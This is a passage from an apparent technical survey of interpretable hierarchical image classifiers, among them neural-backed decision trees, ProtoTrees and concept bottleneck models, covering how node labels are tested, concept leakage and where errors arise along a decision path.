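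Wan and colleagues got different trees from different networks. On CIFAR10, a WideResNet with 97.62% accuracy produced a tree with all the animals on one side and all the vehicles on the other. A smaller ResNet with 93.64% accuracy produced one that grouped frog, cat and airplane together. Wan and colleagues believe that more accurate networks have more sensible weights, so accuracy and interpretability improve together. Two networks are weak evidence for this. The decline that Malashin and colleagues measured also counts against it as a general rule, because the match with WordNet was getting worse while accuracy on the broad groups was still rising slowly.

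Kaufman and Levy (2025), in *Explainable AI Approach using Near Misses Analysis*, recover a hierarchy without using the network's weights. They record which wrong categories a network gives some probability to, such as "American coot" and "goose" for a black swan, and cluster the categories that often appear together. The resulting trees differ between four architectures with top-five accuracies between 90.1% and 93.3%. They suggest that one network might group an orange with fruit and another might group it with oval things. Like the NBDT's trees, these trees summarise similarities in a network's outputs and don't show that the network identifies the group before the member.

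Hierarchical structure also appears in models that weren't given a tree. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) reports that in vision-language models, the representations of narrow concepts cluster around those of the broader concept they belong to. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the search from the output layer of language models, where earlier work had looked, to the intermediate layers. These findings make it more plausible that "animal" corresponds to something inside a network, but they don't establish that the network decides on "animal" before deciding on a narrower category.

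### Testing what a node means

WordNet supplies the names of an NBDT's nodes, but it can fail to give a useful name even when a group makes obvious sense. Kaufman and Levy use the same naming rule, the nearest shared ancestor, and it named a cluster of broccoli, oranges, lemons, figs and other produce "entity". They let a person correct the name to "food".

Wan and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis and test it in four steps:

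1. Propose a meaning for the node, such as animal against vehicle, either from WordNet or by looking at the leaves.
2. Collect pictures of categories that fit the proposed meaning but were absent from training. An elephant is an unseen animal for a network trained on CIFAR10.
3. Pass the pictures through the node and see which branch it favours.
4. Calculate the share that went to the expected branch. If it is low, try another meaning.

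The root of the WideResNet tree sent between 80% and 95% of the unseen animals and vehicles from CIFAR100 down the expected branch. A node that had only memorised its ten training categories would do worse.

They also compared nodes of an NBDT with a flat ResNet18, using unseen categories from TinyImageNet:

| Decision | Unseen categories | Flat network | NBDT node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
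| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

The NBDT leads by 8 to 16 points, but the two columns measure different things. The node chooses between two branches, while the flat network chooses among all ten categories and gets credit only if its top choice belongs to the right group. For a picture of an unseen carnivore, the flat network must answer cat or dog to be right. Random guessing would score 20% for the flat network and 50% for the node, so having only two options may account for some of the node's 16-point lead.

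The comparison of animals with vehicles is better, since all ten categories fall on one side or the other. Even there, judging the flat network by its top category can be misleading. If it assigns 40% to "plane" and 20% each to cat, dog and bird, its answer counts as "vehicle", although its probabilities for animals add up to 60%. Wan and colleagues did not add up the probabilities on each side, which would have been the fair test.

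Valmadre did add them up, and his results offer the NBDT some support. His classifiers with separate decisions at each node were more competitive on unseen categories than on familiar ones. However, the best method on unseen categories was a flat softmax in which each category's score includes its ancestors' scores, so the network could benefit from the hierarchy without deciding step by step.

The table also gives reason to doubt one of the names, "placental or vertebrate". Placental mammals are vertebrates, so the two are not alternatives, and 54.89% is little better than chance if the two sides are about equally common.

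Wan and colleagues passed pictures of seashores, a category the network was not trained on, through the tree. Although the pictures contained no ships, 88% went to a group that they describe as vehicles with a blue context, mostly to "ship". The branch named "vehicle" evidently responds to water as well as to vehicles. A test that uses only pictures of animals and vehicles in their usual surroundings would miss this, because the background and the object lead to the same branch. Pictures of a duck on a lake or a boat on a trailer would separate the effect of the object from that of the background.

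The other category was teddy bears, 90% of which went to "animal" and 30% to "dog". Wan and colleagues see this as the model generalising to stuffed animals. It could equally mean that the branch detects fur. On a test restricted to real animals and vehicles, a branch that detects fur would score almost the same as one that detects animals if most of the animals had fur.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checks whether the usual ways of scoring a label can detect such mistakes. It replaces a correct label with one that covers too little in one test and too much in the other. A good score should fall in both tests. Ordinary correlation between the label and the unit's activity passed both, but rank-based correlation failed.

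*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) shows why it matters to test a unit's label on pictures without the named concept. The study labelled 64 units of an image network and confirmed a label if at least 80% of new pictures of the concept activated the unit. It confirmed 32 labels, including "field". New pictures of fields activated that unit 93.75% of the time, but so did 74.96% of pictures without a field.

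### Testing a name by intervention

Changing the vehicle in an image while keeping the water, or the reverse, directly tests which of them a "vehicle" node responds to. *LINE* (2026) runs this kind of test on single units in ResNet50, using an image-editing model to remove the object named by a unit's label and leave the rest of the scene in place. Removing the volcano or the steam train reduced the activity of the units with those labels almost to zero. The same test would work for an NBDT if the ship were removed from a harbour scene to see whether the node still favours "vehicle". The method depends on the editing model leaving everything else unchanged, and *LINE* acknowledges limits to the protocol.

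Editing the picture tests what a name means, but not whether the network uses the thing named. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) stresses that these are separate questions. Part of a network can have a clear causal role before anyone finds a human interpretation for it, and a correlation establishes neither the role nor the interpretation. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which concerns a model for particle physics data, requires a label to meet three conditions. The unit must be associated with the concept on data not used to find it, it must be selective for that concept, and altering it must change a particular output more than altering comparable units does.

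*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent the correctness of an answer, uses three methods of altering a representation. Steering adds a direction to the model's internal state, with random directions as a control. An interchange swaps part of the state between two inputs to see whether the prediction flips. Erasure removes the direction to see whether the model depends on it.

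Steering would prove nothing if applied to the last layer of an NBDT. The difference between the animal and vehicle scores is ⟨n_animal − n_vehicle, x⟩, where n_animal and n_vehicle are the averaged weight vectors. Adding α(n_animal − n_vehicle) to the features x raises that difference by α‖n_animal − n_vehicle‖², which is positive for any positive α. The root's decision must therefore shift toward "animal", regardless of what "animal" means or how the backbone computed the features.

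An informative experiment would have to intervene in the backbone. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes such an experiment for language models, with prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Reaching the answer, "Austin", plausibly requires the intermediate step "Texas". The method groups internal features under names like "Texas", suppresses one group and amplifies another, and measures the effect on the output. As a control, it does the same with an equal number of unnamed features from the same layers. The counterpart for an NBDT, which nobody seems to have published, would be to find features in an earlier layer that represent "animal", suppress them, and check whether the network can still tell cats from dogs.

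## Other kinds of intermediate decision

An NBDT chooses between groups of categories, and people name those groups only after training. In other designs, each step is a test on the pixels, a yes-or-no question, a comparison with part of a stored photograph, or a score for a named concept. Several of these designs tie the label more closely to the steps the user sees, and some fix the meaning of each step before training. Most lose more accuracy than an NBDT does.

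### A tree trained on a network's answers

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, left out the backbone. Every inner node of their tree works directly on the input. Node i has a filter wᵢ, which holds one weight for each pixel, and a constant bᵢ. The probability of taking the right-hand branch is

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x · wᵢ + bᵢ))

Here x · wᵢ is the sum of the pixels, each multiplied by its weight, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. A larger β pushes that probability closer to 0 or 1. If the sum in the inner brackets is 0.8, the right branch gets 69% when β is 1 and 92% when β is 3. Each leaf holds a list of probabilities for all the categories, which is the same for every picture that reaches it. The tree's answer comes from the leaf with the highest path probability.

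Such trees overfit easily because a node near the bottom receives only a small share of the training pictures. Frosst and Hinton addressed this with distillation. They first trained an ordinary network, then trained the tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's output probabilities. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a tree with eight levels of decisions reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels alone and 96.76% with distillation. The network reached 99.21%.

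The user sees each filter along the path as a small picture. In a tree with four levels, one node separates 3s from 8s, and its filter responds to the two places where extra ink would turn a 3 into an 8. In a tree that predicts the outcome of Connect Four games, the first filter separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. The nodes have no names, so the user has to work out what each filter means.

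The path faithfully explains the tree's answer, but it does not explain the network that trained the tree. Frosst and Hinton intend the tree to replace the network. As with the NBDT, the published accuracies only set limits on how often the tree and the network agree. On the digits, they agree on between 96.0% and 97.6% of examples. On a dataset of numerical measurements of capital letters, the tree reached 81.0% accuracy and the networks that trained it reached 95.9%, so they agree on at most 85.1% of examples. Even perfect agreement on labels would not show that the network tests for the same strokes as the tree.

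Pixel filters suit digits and game boards because a given position means much the same thing in every example. In a photograph, a cat can be anywhere, so no single weighting of the pixels will detect an ear wherever it appears.

### Yes-or-no questions about attributes

Alaniz and Akata (2019), in *Explainable Observer-Classifier for Explainable Binary Decisions*, divided the work between two networks. The observer receives the picture's features. The classifier never receives them and has to work from the observer's yes-or-no answers. Each round has three steps:

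1. The classifier selects an attribute, such as "furry", using its record of the earlier answers.
2. The observer returns 1 if it detects the attribute and 0 if it does not.
3. The classifier updates its record and gives every category a new probability.

The exchange stops when one category is probable enough or the number of questions reaches a limit. The training loss averages the classifier's error over all rounds, which rewards questions that determine the category early.

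This is stricter than an NBDT because the label depends only on the answers, and each question depends on the answers before it. After six questions, the classifier has received six bits about the picture. However, only the classifier works in sequence, since the observer predicts all the attributes at once, whichever one the classifier selects.

An optional second term in the loss penalises answers that contradict human attribute labels, so that the answers take on the meanings of those labels. Without this term, the two networks learn their own unnamed attributes.

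| Dataset | Flat network | Unnamed attributes | Named attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWA2 (50 kinds of animal) | 96.04% | 95.34% | 89.78% |
| aPY (mixed objects and animals) | 88.78% | 82.59% | 76.69% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 80.12% | 70.55% | 44.68% |
| ImageNet | 73.01% | 60.77% | no attribute labels |

Wan and colleagues compare their NBDT with the observer-classifier's 60.77% accuracy on ImageNet. That figure is for the version with unnamed attributes, so a user would see a series of yes-or-no answers to questions that nobody can put into words. Naming the attributes lowers accuracy sharply where the categories are similar. On the birds, the unnamed version had already lost 10 points, and the named version lost another 26. Alaniz and Akata explain that separating closely related species takes many attributes, most of them absent from any given species, which makes the tree lopsided.

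When the answers do have names, the path can show where the model starts to treat two similar pictures differently. In an example from Alaniz and Akata, two photographs of tigers get the same first five answers but differ on the sixth, which is about stripes. The model answered no for one of them, a white tiger, and labelled it "lion". Alaniz and Akata say that the picture shows no stripes, so the answer was correct and the mistake came from the rule that tigers are striped. A user who checked each answer against the picture would therefore not find the mistake.

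They also found that on AWA2, 97.22% of answers matched the human labels when the final label was right and 83.95% when it was wrong. They conclude that users could spot wrong predictions by their flawed steps, but they didn't test this with users. Part of the drop follows from the set-up, because the human labels describe the true species and the classifier uses only the answers, so a wrong final label usually requires answers that don't fit the true species.

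The difference is much smaller on the birds (75.27% against 71.52%). About a quarter of the answers behind correct labels contradict what the dataset records for that species. Some answers may therefore work as a code shared by the two networks, giving the classifier information that differs from what their names mean.

### Comparing parts of a picture with stored patches

The ProtoTree, which Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) introduced in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, needs no attribute labels. Each inner node stores a prototype, a list of numbers that represents a small piece of a training picture. The backbone divides a new picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and gives each cell its own features. At node n, the tree finds the cell whose features z* lie closest to the prototype pₙ and computes

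p(right) = exp(−‖z* − pₙ‖)

where ‖z* − pₙ‖ is the distance between the two. An exact match gives a probability of 1. The right branch stays the likelier one as long as the distance is below 0.69. As in a soft decision tree, each leaf holds learned probabilities for all the categories.

During training, the prototypes can take any values. Afterwards, Nauta and colleagues replace each one with the nearest cell from a training picture, so that each node can be displayed as an image. This barely changes the accuracy, because training had already moved the prototypes close to real cells. The user sees a series of patches, each marked present or absent. For instance, the model classifies a bird with a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye as "Scarlet Tanager", though these descriptions are a person's interpretation of the patches.

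A ProtoTree loses little accuracy when it switches from soft to hard inference. On CUB, accuracy falls from 82.20% to 82.07%, and the two methods give the same label for 98.7% of the pictures. The user can therefore follow a path of about eight comparisons that actually produces the label. The NBDT lost more than 3 points in the same switch on TinyImageNet.

The best conventional systems that Nauta and colleagues list for the same image size reach 87.5% accuracy on CUB and 93.8% on photographs of cars. A single ProtoTree reaches 82.2% and 86.6%. Averaging five trees closes most of the gap, at 87.2% and 91.5%, but a user must then check up to 45 comparisons to see the whole explanation for how a bird was classified.

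Some prototypes show the background. One path to "White-breasted Nuthatch" includes a patch of sky, and one tree separates the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern by a green leaf, because the terns in the training pictures usually have sky or water behind them. Nauta and colleagues count this as a strength, since users can see a bias in the tree that they would miss in a flat network. That is fair when the patch plainly shows a leaf, but they also report that it is not always clear why the model rates a picture as similar to a prototype. Prototypes near the root can also be hard to interpret, because a single patch has to divide all the birds into two groups. In a deep network, the features of a cell also depend on pixels around it, so the rectangle shown to the user may leave out part of what produced the match.

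### Predicting named concepts before the label

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses a fixed list of named concepts. The networks score each concept and then compute the label from the scores alone. For knee X-rays, the ten concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label is an arthritis grade from 0 to 3. For the birds in CUB, the concepts are 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The concepts form a single layer of intermediate decisions, with no tree or order among them.

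If g is the part that turns a picture x into concept scores and f is the part that turns the scores into a label, the prediction is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways:

- Independent: g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns separately to predict the label from the true concept values.
- Sequential: g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces.
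- Joint: both learn together from the label loss plus λ times the concept loss.

| Training | Knee X-rays: root mean square error, in grades | Birds: share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck doesn't hurt performance. On the birds, it performs 2.4 to 6.8 points worse than the standard network and 3.7 to 8.1 points worse than the network in the last row. The last row is a fairer comparison because that network had the same concept labels to learn from.

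The concepts also made the label less dependent on the background. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own kind of scene for training, then reassigned the scenes for testing. The standard network mislabelled 62.7% of the test birds, and the bottleneck models still mislabelled between 48.2% and 49.6%. Several species share each concept, so the bottleneck models had learned each concept against several backgrounds.

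### Correcting a concept

A user who sees that a model has wrongly detected bone spurs can correct that score, and the model will recompute the label. Changing the score also tests whether this intermediate decision has a causal effect on the label, which a user cannot test by reading a flat classifier's list of probabilities.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing scores with the true values from the dataset. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, and the researchers call for more careful human studies. The results on birds are also optimistic because each correction reveals part of the answer. To remove noise from the labels, the researchers gave all training birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so the "true" wing colour depends only on the species.

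A correction can also make the prediction worse. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the X-rays, joint training put far more weight on the label than on the concepts. Replacing the scores with the true values then slightly increased the error, because f had learned to use scores that no longer measured the concepts they were named after. With all ten concepts corrected, the independent model did best, since its f had learned from true values.

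Correcting concepts cannot fix every error, because f can produce a wrong label from correct concepts, as *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) points out. For errors that start in the concepts, its method stores past corrections and reuses them on similar inputs, so the user does not have to repeat them. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that an informed choice of which concepts to correct first could reduce the label error more than tenfold compared with the existing procedure, for the same number of corrections.

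*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a newer version of the experiment, which raises the score of every concept that the labels mark as present in a picture. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet and from 76.46% to 83.16% on CUB. A control that shuffled the link between labels and scores indicated that the gain depends on matching each concept to its own score. On CUB, the procedure corrected 60.67% of the wrong classifications but also overturned 9.92% of the right ones, even though it raised the scores only of concepts marked as present.

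A correction bypasses g, so it does not test what a concept's name means. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) therefore treats editing the input to add or remove a concept as a separate kind of intervention.

### Leakage

Suppose a dataset contains only ducks and swans, and one concept is "webbed feet". Both birds have webbed feet, so the true value of this concept cannot help to tell them apart. But a network could learn to give ducks a score of 0.90 and swans a score of 0.95, and f could learn to use the difference. The user would see "webbed feet: yes" for every bird, and would not see that the correct label depended on the difference in scores. Researchers call this leakage.

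Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the usual definition in terms of mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how many bits A reveals about B. A concept leaks information about the label when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the learned score, C is the true value and Y is the label. In the example, the true value reveals 0 bits about the species and the score reveals 1 bit. Scores can also leak information about other concepts, and the definition is the same with another concept in place of Y.

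In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested for leakage by limiting the knee model to one concept at a time. They compared its error with that of a predictor that received that concept's true value.

| Source of the concept values | Error with one concept (lowest to highest of ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
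| Sequential training | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

Under joint training, the score for a single concept predicts the grade almost as well as all ten scores do, and much better than the concept's true value does. The score must therefore carry other information about the grade. Under independent and sequential training, the error for a single concept is close to the error with its true value, although sequential training's error is slightly lower on nine of the ten concepts. Corrections help so much on the X-rays because using all ten true values reduces the error to 0.16, as the last column shows.

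Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps for concepts in CUB and found that predictions of "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and predictions of "leg colour" did not depend on the leg, whether the parts of the network were trained jointly or independently. They warn that saliency methods may be unsuited to the task. However, the concept labels could explain the result. If every bird of a species has the same recorded leg colour, a network can predict the colour by first recognising the species. The backbone would then identify the species before the concept, although the user sees the concept first.

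### Measuring and reducing leakage

Mutual information is hard to estimate for scores that vary continuously, so researchers have proposed several practical measures. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) scores each concept separately for the extra information it carries about the label and the other concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains two simple classifiers to predict the label, one from true concepts and one from predicted concepts. It starts with the concepts least correlated with the label and adds the rest one at a time. If the classifier trained on predicted concepts does better, those concepts must contain extra information about the label.

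Independent training is the simplest remedy, because it trains f without the scores, so f cannot learn to use a signal hidden in them. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest it may be the only one of the three schemes that works as intended. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead adds a requirement that the true concept predict the learned representation, as well as the reverse. In the webbed-feet example, this would push the scores of 0.90 and 0.95 toward a single value, since both birds have the same true concept.

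Espinosa Zarlenga objects to removing all leakage because a list of concepts is rarely complete. For example, a model that classifies reptiles from a list without "scales" will do badly if it can use only the listed concepts. In his experiments on CUB, shortening the list harmed independently trained models more than models that can leak. He calls leakage benign if the model still gives accurate labels after a user supplies the correct concepts, and he proposes training models directly for this accuracy.

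This is a good argument about accuracy and correction, but a weaker one about explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a user cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that the same is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts. It is not true of a model whose f receives only yes-or-no values, because the label then depends only on the values the user sees, even if the missing concepts make it wrong more often. He also regards shortcuts, such as relying on the background, as a legitimate concern that his argument does not resolve.

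### Arranging concepts in a tree

*Concept Flow Models* builds a tree of decisions about concepts, starting by grouping categories whose pictures have similar average features in CLIP. A language model writes candidate phrases, and each inner node gets its own small set. The node scores each phrase by its similarity to the picture, then weighs the scores to get the branch probabilities. For one photograph of a cat, "fur texture" contributes to "animal", and "pointed ears" to the next decision. A flat bottleneck model given the same photograph also used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

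The paper tests for leakage by replacing the phrases with random ones from a dictionary. On CIFAR10, this lowers the accuracy of a flat bottleneck only from 90.93% to 89.20%, so the meaning of its concepts contributes little to its accuracy. The concept tree's accuracy drops from 91.59% to 76.46%. The difference is smaller on TinyImageNet, where the flat model loses 1.1 points and the tree loses 5.9.

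Random phrases can work because each phrase score is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers that the version of CLIP in these tests uses to describe a picture. The scores for 512 independent phrases determine all 512 numbers, so a classifier can recover everything in the features whatever the phrases mean. Distinguishing ten categories takes far fewer phrases. The tree is less susceptible to this mainly because its 60 phrases were divided among four nodes. When each node received as many random phrases as the whole flat model, the tree's accuracy closely tracked the flat model's.

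Another of the paper's experiments measures how much accuracy is lost to the tree and how much to the concepts. A flat classifier on the same features reaches 94.75% on CIFAR10. Adding the tree without phrases gives 94.67%, and adding the phrases lowers this to 92.26%. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, the three figures are 94.52%, 93.73% and 85.44%. Almost all of the drop in accuracy comes from making the decisions depend on named concepts.

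The choice of groups also affects accuracy. The published NBDT comparisons left this effect untested because they did not include a random tree. Random groups reduce the concept tree's accuracy from 92.26% to 90.82% on CIFAR10 and from 65.79% to 60.44% on CUB. Clustering the weights of a trained classifier, as an NBDT does, gives 91.00% on CIFAR10 and 66.24% on CUB.

The displayed phrases can still be false. The path for a photograph of a Belted Kingfisher included "orange streaks", which the bird in the picture did not have. The paper attributes this to CLIP, which compares a phrase with the whole picture and does not locate the feature the phrase describes. The explanations can also be long. On TinyImageNet, the tree uses an average of 92 phrases per category, which is far fewer than the 360 or more of a flat model but more than most people would check.

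### Steps stated in words

Vision-language models can express intermediate decisions in ordinary sentences. In experiments by Mesabah and colleagues, the answer to one question selected the next, so the label had to depend on the stated answers. When a model writes its steps and its label in a single reply, the label can depend directly on the picture, and the written steps may contribute little.

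One property to check is taxonomic consistency, meaning that the broad category agrees with the narrow one. If a classifier computes the probability of "bird" by adding up the probabilities of all the bird species, "bird" can never be less probable than "robin". A model that writes out two answers has no such constraint, so it can call the same picture a reptile in one and a robin in the other. Accuracy at each level does not show how often this happens. A model that names the broad category correctly for 95% of pictures and the narrow one for 80% may get both right for anywhere from 75% to 80% of pictures. Even perfect consistency would not show which category the model decided first.

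To test whether a step the model writes affects its answer, an experimenter has to change that step, much like correcting a concept. For example, the experimenter can replace "striped" with "not striped" and let the model continue. If the label is still "tiger", it did not depend on that statement, at least while the other clues were present. If the label changes, the model used the statement but may not have based it on the picture.

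### The designs compared

The accuracy figures below compare each design with its own baseline, so they indicate how much accuracy each design loses but do not rank the designs. The ProtoTree is compared with the best conventional system listed for each dataset, the written questions with direct prompting, and the other designs with flat networks.

| Design | One decision | Source of its meaning | Change in accuracy | Main failure |
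|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBDT | Which group of categories? | WordNet name, added after training | +1.2 to −0.6 points | Groups follow the background or have no name |
| Soft decision tree | Is a weighted sum of pixels high or low? | The user's reading of the filter | −2.5 points on digits | Depends on where things are in the picture |
| Observer-classifier, unnamed | Is an attribute present? | None | +0.1 to −12.2 points | Nobody can say what the question was |
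| Observer-classifier, named | Is an attribute present? | Human attribute labels | −6.3 to −35.4 points | Answers contradict the labels, and similar categories are hard to separate |
| ProtoTree | Does any part resemble this patch? | The user's reading of the patch | −5.3 points on birds, −7.2 on cars | Patches show background or an unclear resemblance |
| Concept bottleneck | How strongly is each concept present? | Human concept labels | No loss on X-rays, −2.4 to −6.8 points on birds | Leakage |
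| Concept tree | Which branch do these phrases favour? | Phrases from a language model | −3.0 to −10.4 points | Phrases describe things not in the picture |
| Written questions | Which answer fits the picture? | The wording of the question | −3.9 to −65.1 points | Wrong or unusable answers |

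## Finding the decision at which the model is uncertain or wrong

In a tree, every wrong prediction can be traced to the first node where the path to the predicted label leaves the path to the true one. If a classifier labels a cat "truck", the error is at the root, which should have led to "animal". If it labels the cat "dog", the error is one node lower. Finding the error this way requires the true label, which someone relying on the classifier usually doesn't have. They can see only where the model is most uncertain, which is the node with the highest entropy.

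The most uncertain decision is also where the error occurs when the model gets a close decision wrong. Suppose that, for a picture of a cat, the root assigns 55% to "vehicle" and the node below assigns 98% to "truck". The user sees that the root decision is uncertain, looks at the picture again and finds the mistake. But if the root assigns 98% to "vehicle" and the node below assigns 60% to "truck", the entropy is highest at the choice between car and truck, where both answers are wrong.

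Under soft inference, a path can go wrong even at a node that ranked the correct branch first. In the earlier example, the root gave "animal" 52% and "vehicle" 48%, but soft inference chose "car" because the node below "vehicle" gave it a very high probability. If the picture had shown a cat, the path would have gone wrong at the root, even though the root ranked "animal" first.

Confident errors are not rare. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) tested two systems that sort short texts into categories, an online service called Jev and a model called Laya that Joy ran locally. Jev chose directly among 150 labels for 1,000 requests to a virtual assistant and got 90 wrong. In 28 of those, it gave the wrong label a probability of at least 80%. Laya sorted 500 factual questions by the kind of answer they call for. It gave its chosen label a probability of at least 80% on 127 questions,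 and 65 of those labels were wrong. Regrouping the same outputs into a tree would not have exposed these errors, because a label can have a probability of at least 80% only if every decision on the path to it does too.

### Two paths with similar confidence

The tree is more useful when the final probability is low. Suppose two pictures each pass through three two-way decisions:

| | First decision | Second decision | Third decision | Path probability |
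|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A, probability of the branch taken | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.466 |
| Picture A, entropy in bits | 0.24 | 0.19 | 1.00 | |
| Picture B, probability of the branch taken | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.512 |
| Picture B, entropy in bits | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | |

A user who sees only the final probabilities would treat the two pictures alike. The paths show that the model is uncertain about one decision for picture A, between two closely related categories, and somewhat uncertain about every decision for picture B.

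The full flat distribution already contains this information. For picture A, it gives 46.6% to each of two categories and 6.9% to all the others together, so the top two entries are enough to show the uncertainty. For picture B, it gives 51.2% to the predicted category, 12.8% to its neighbour in the tree, 16% to the group rejected at the second decision and 20% to the group rejected at the first. If that last group has forty categories with 0.5% each, the 20% is easy to miss in a long list. The tree shows the total directly, although anyone with the list and the tree could calculate it using the chain rule.

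Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *H²EDL*, describe the same problem with aircraft. A classifier that gives "Boeing 737-800" a probability of 0.4 may be sure of the 737 and undecided between its variants, or it may have spread the other 0.6 across unrelated manufacturers. Their network also reports something that entropy leaves out. At a node with K branches, it computes an amount of evidence eₖ for each branch, which can be zero but not negative. In the basic version, the branch probability and the vacuity, a measure of missing evidence, are

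pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / (Σe + K)  and  u = K / (Σe + K)

With two branches and evidence of 98 for each, both probabilities are 50%, the entropy is one bit, and the vacuity is 0.01. With no evidence for either branch, the probabilities and entropy are the same, but the vacuity is 1. A picture of a cat beside a dog might produce the first result, and a picture too dark to make out might produce the second.

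Liu and Zhuang measured accuracy, calibration and the severity of mistakes, but did not check whether wrong predictions go wrong at the node with the highest vacuity, so their experiments do not test the idea as a way to find errors. They describe the resulting profile as showing where belief stops, not as a calibrated estimate of uncertainty.

### Searching for ambiguous labels

Wan and colleagues looked for ambiguous labels in ImageNet by searching for pictures like picture A, where the network is uncertain about only one decision. They reason that such a decision is probably between two plausible answers. They scored each picture by its path entropy, which they define as the largest node entropy on the predicted path minus the smallest. Picture A scores 0.81 and picture B scores 0. One of their examples shows two animals of different classes. The NBDT is uncertain only at the decision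 between them, while a flat ResNet18 gives one class a high probability.

They ran models trained on TinyImageNet on ImageNet's validation pictures and displayed the pictures with the highest scores. They judged that half of these contained more than one object that could have been the label. For comparison, they selected pictures for which a flat ResNet18 split most of its probability between two classes. Half of these showed familiar classes, such as bees and oranges, with no visible ambiguity.

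Selected images are weak evidence. Wan and colleagues do not report how many ambiguous labels their score misses, or how many of the flat network's other pictures were ambiguous, so the two halves cannot be compared. ImageNet also has five times as many categories as TinyImageNet, so many of the pictures belong to categories the models were not trained on. A high score may therefore come from an unfamiliar object rather than an ambiguous label.

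The score does not detect uncertainty that is spread evenly along the path, so picture B scores zero. It also tends to be higher for longer paths, because an extra node can widen the gap between the largest and smallest entropy but not narrow it.

### Where the errors occur

Wan and colleagues report that about 37% of their NBDT's errors on CIFAR10 occur at the final binary decision, between two leaves. In these cases every earlier decision is correct, so a user who checks "animal" and "mammal" against the picture finds nothing wrong, and only the final decision's probability can signal a possible error.

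An NBDT builds its tree by clustering categories that the network easily confuses, which probably contributes to this. Errors should then fall near the bottom of the tree, where the upper decisions don't reveal them. When Bertinetto and colleagues trained networks with randomised trees, mistakes happened at much higher branches.

In Joy's experiments, the location of errors varied widely between systems and datasets. Each system first chose a broad category and then a label within it, with no way back:

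| System and task | Wrong labels | Wrong broad category | Right category, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, factual questions | 215 of 500 | 54% | 46% |
| Jev, assistant requests (CLINC150) | 354 of 1,000 | 90% | 10% |
| Jev, assistant requests (MASSIVE) | 341 of 1,000 | 79% | 21% |
| Laya, factual questions | 333 of 500 | 16% | 84% |
| Laya, assistant requests (CLINC150) | 661 of 1,000 | 90% | 10% |
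| Laya, assistant requests (MASSIVE) | 671 of 1,000 | 78% | 22% |

In Liu and Zhuang's image classifiers, mistakes at a single four-way choice account for 70 to 74% of the wrong labels on skin lesions. On aircraft, 54% of H²EDL's errors have the wrong manufacturer. If depth is counted from zero at the manufacturer, the average depth of its errors implies that about 21% first go wrong at the aircraft family and 25% at the variant.

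Such a breakdown is useful to developers, who have the true labels. From Jev's results on CLINC150, they could conclude that the broad categories need work, since Jev chose the right label 94.6% of the time once it had the right category. One of its errors suggests that an ambiguous category name can be a cause. When Joy asked Jev directly about a request for help with an electricity bill, Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 100%. When Joy asked for the broad category, Jev favoured "utility", a word that can also mean an electricity supplier. It gave 0% to "banking", the category under which the dataset files bill payments. Combining the answers therefore produced the wrong label, "calculator".

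### Confidence below a wrong turn

The probabilities at a node always sum to one, so the node divides all its probability among its branches even when every category below it is wrong. Suppose a classifier sends a picture of a truck to "animal", where the logits are 4 for cat and 1 for dog. The node gives "cat" 95%, with an entropy of only 0.28 bits. This means only that the truck scored higher for cat than for dog.

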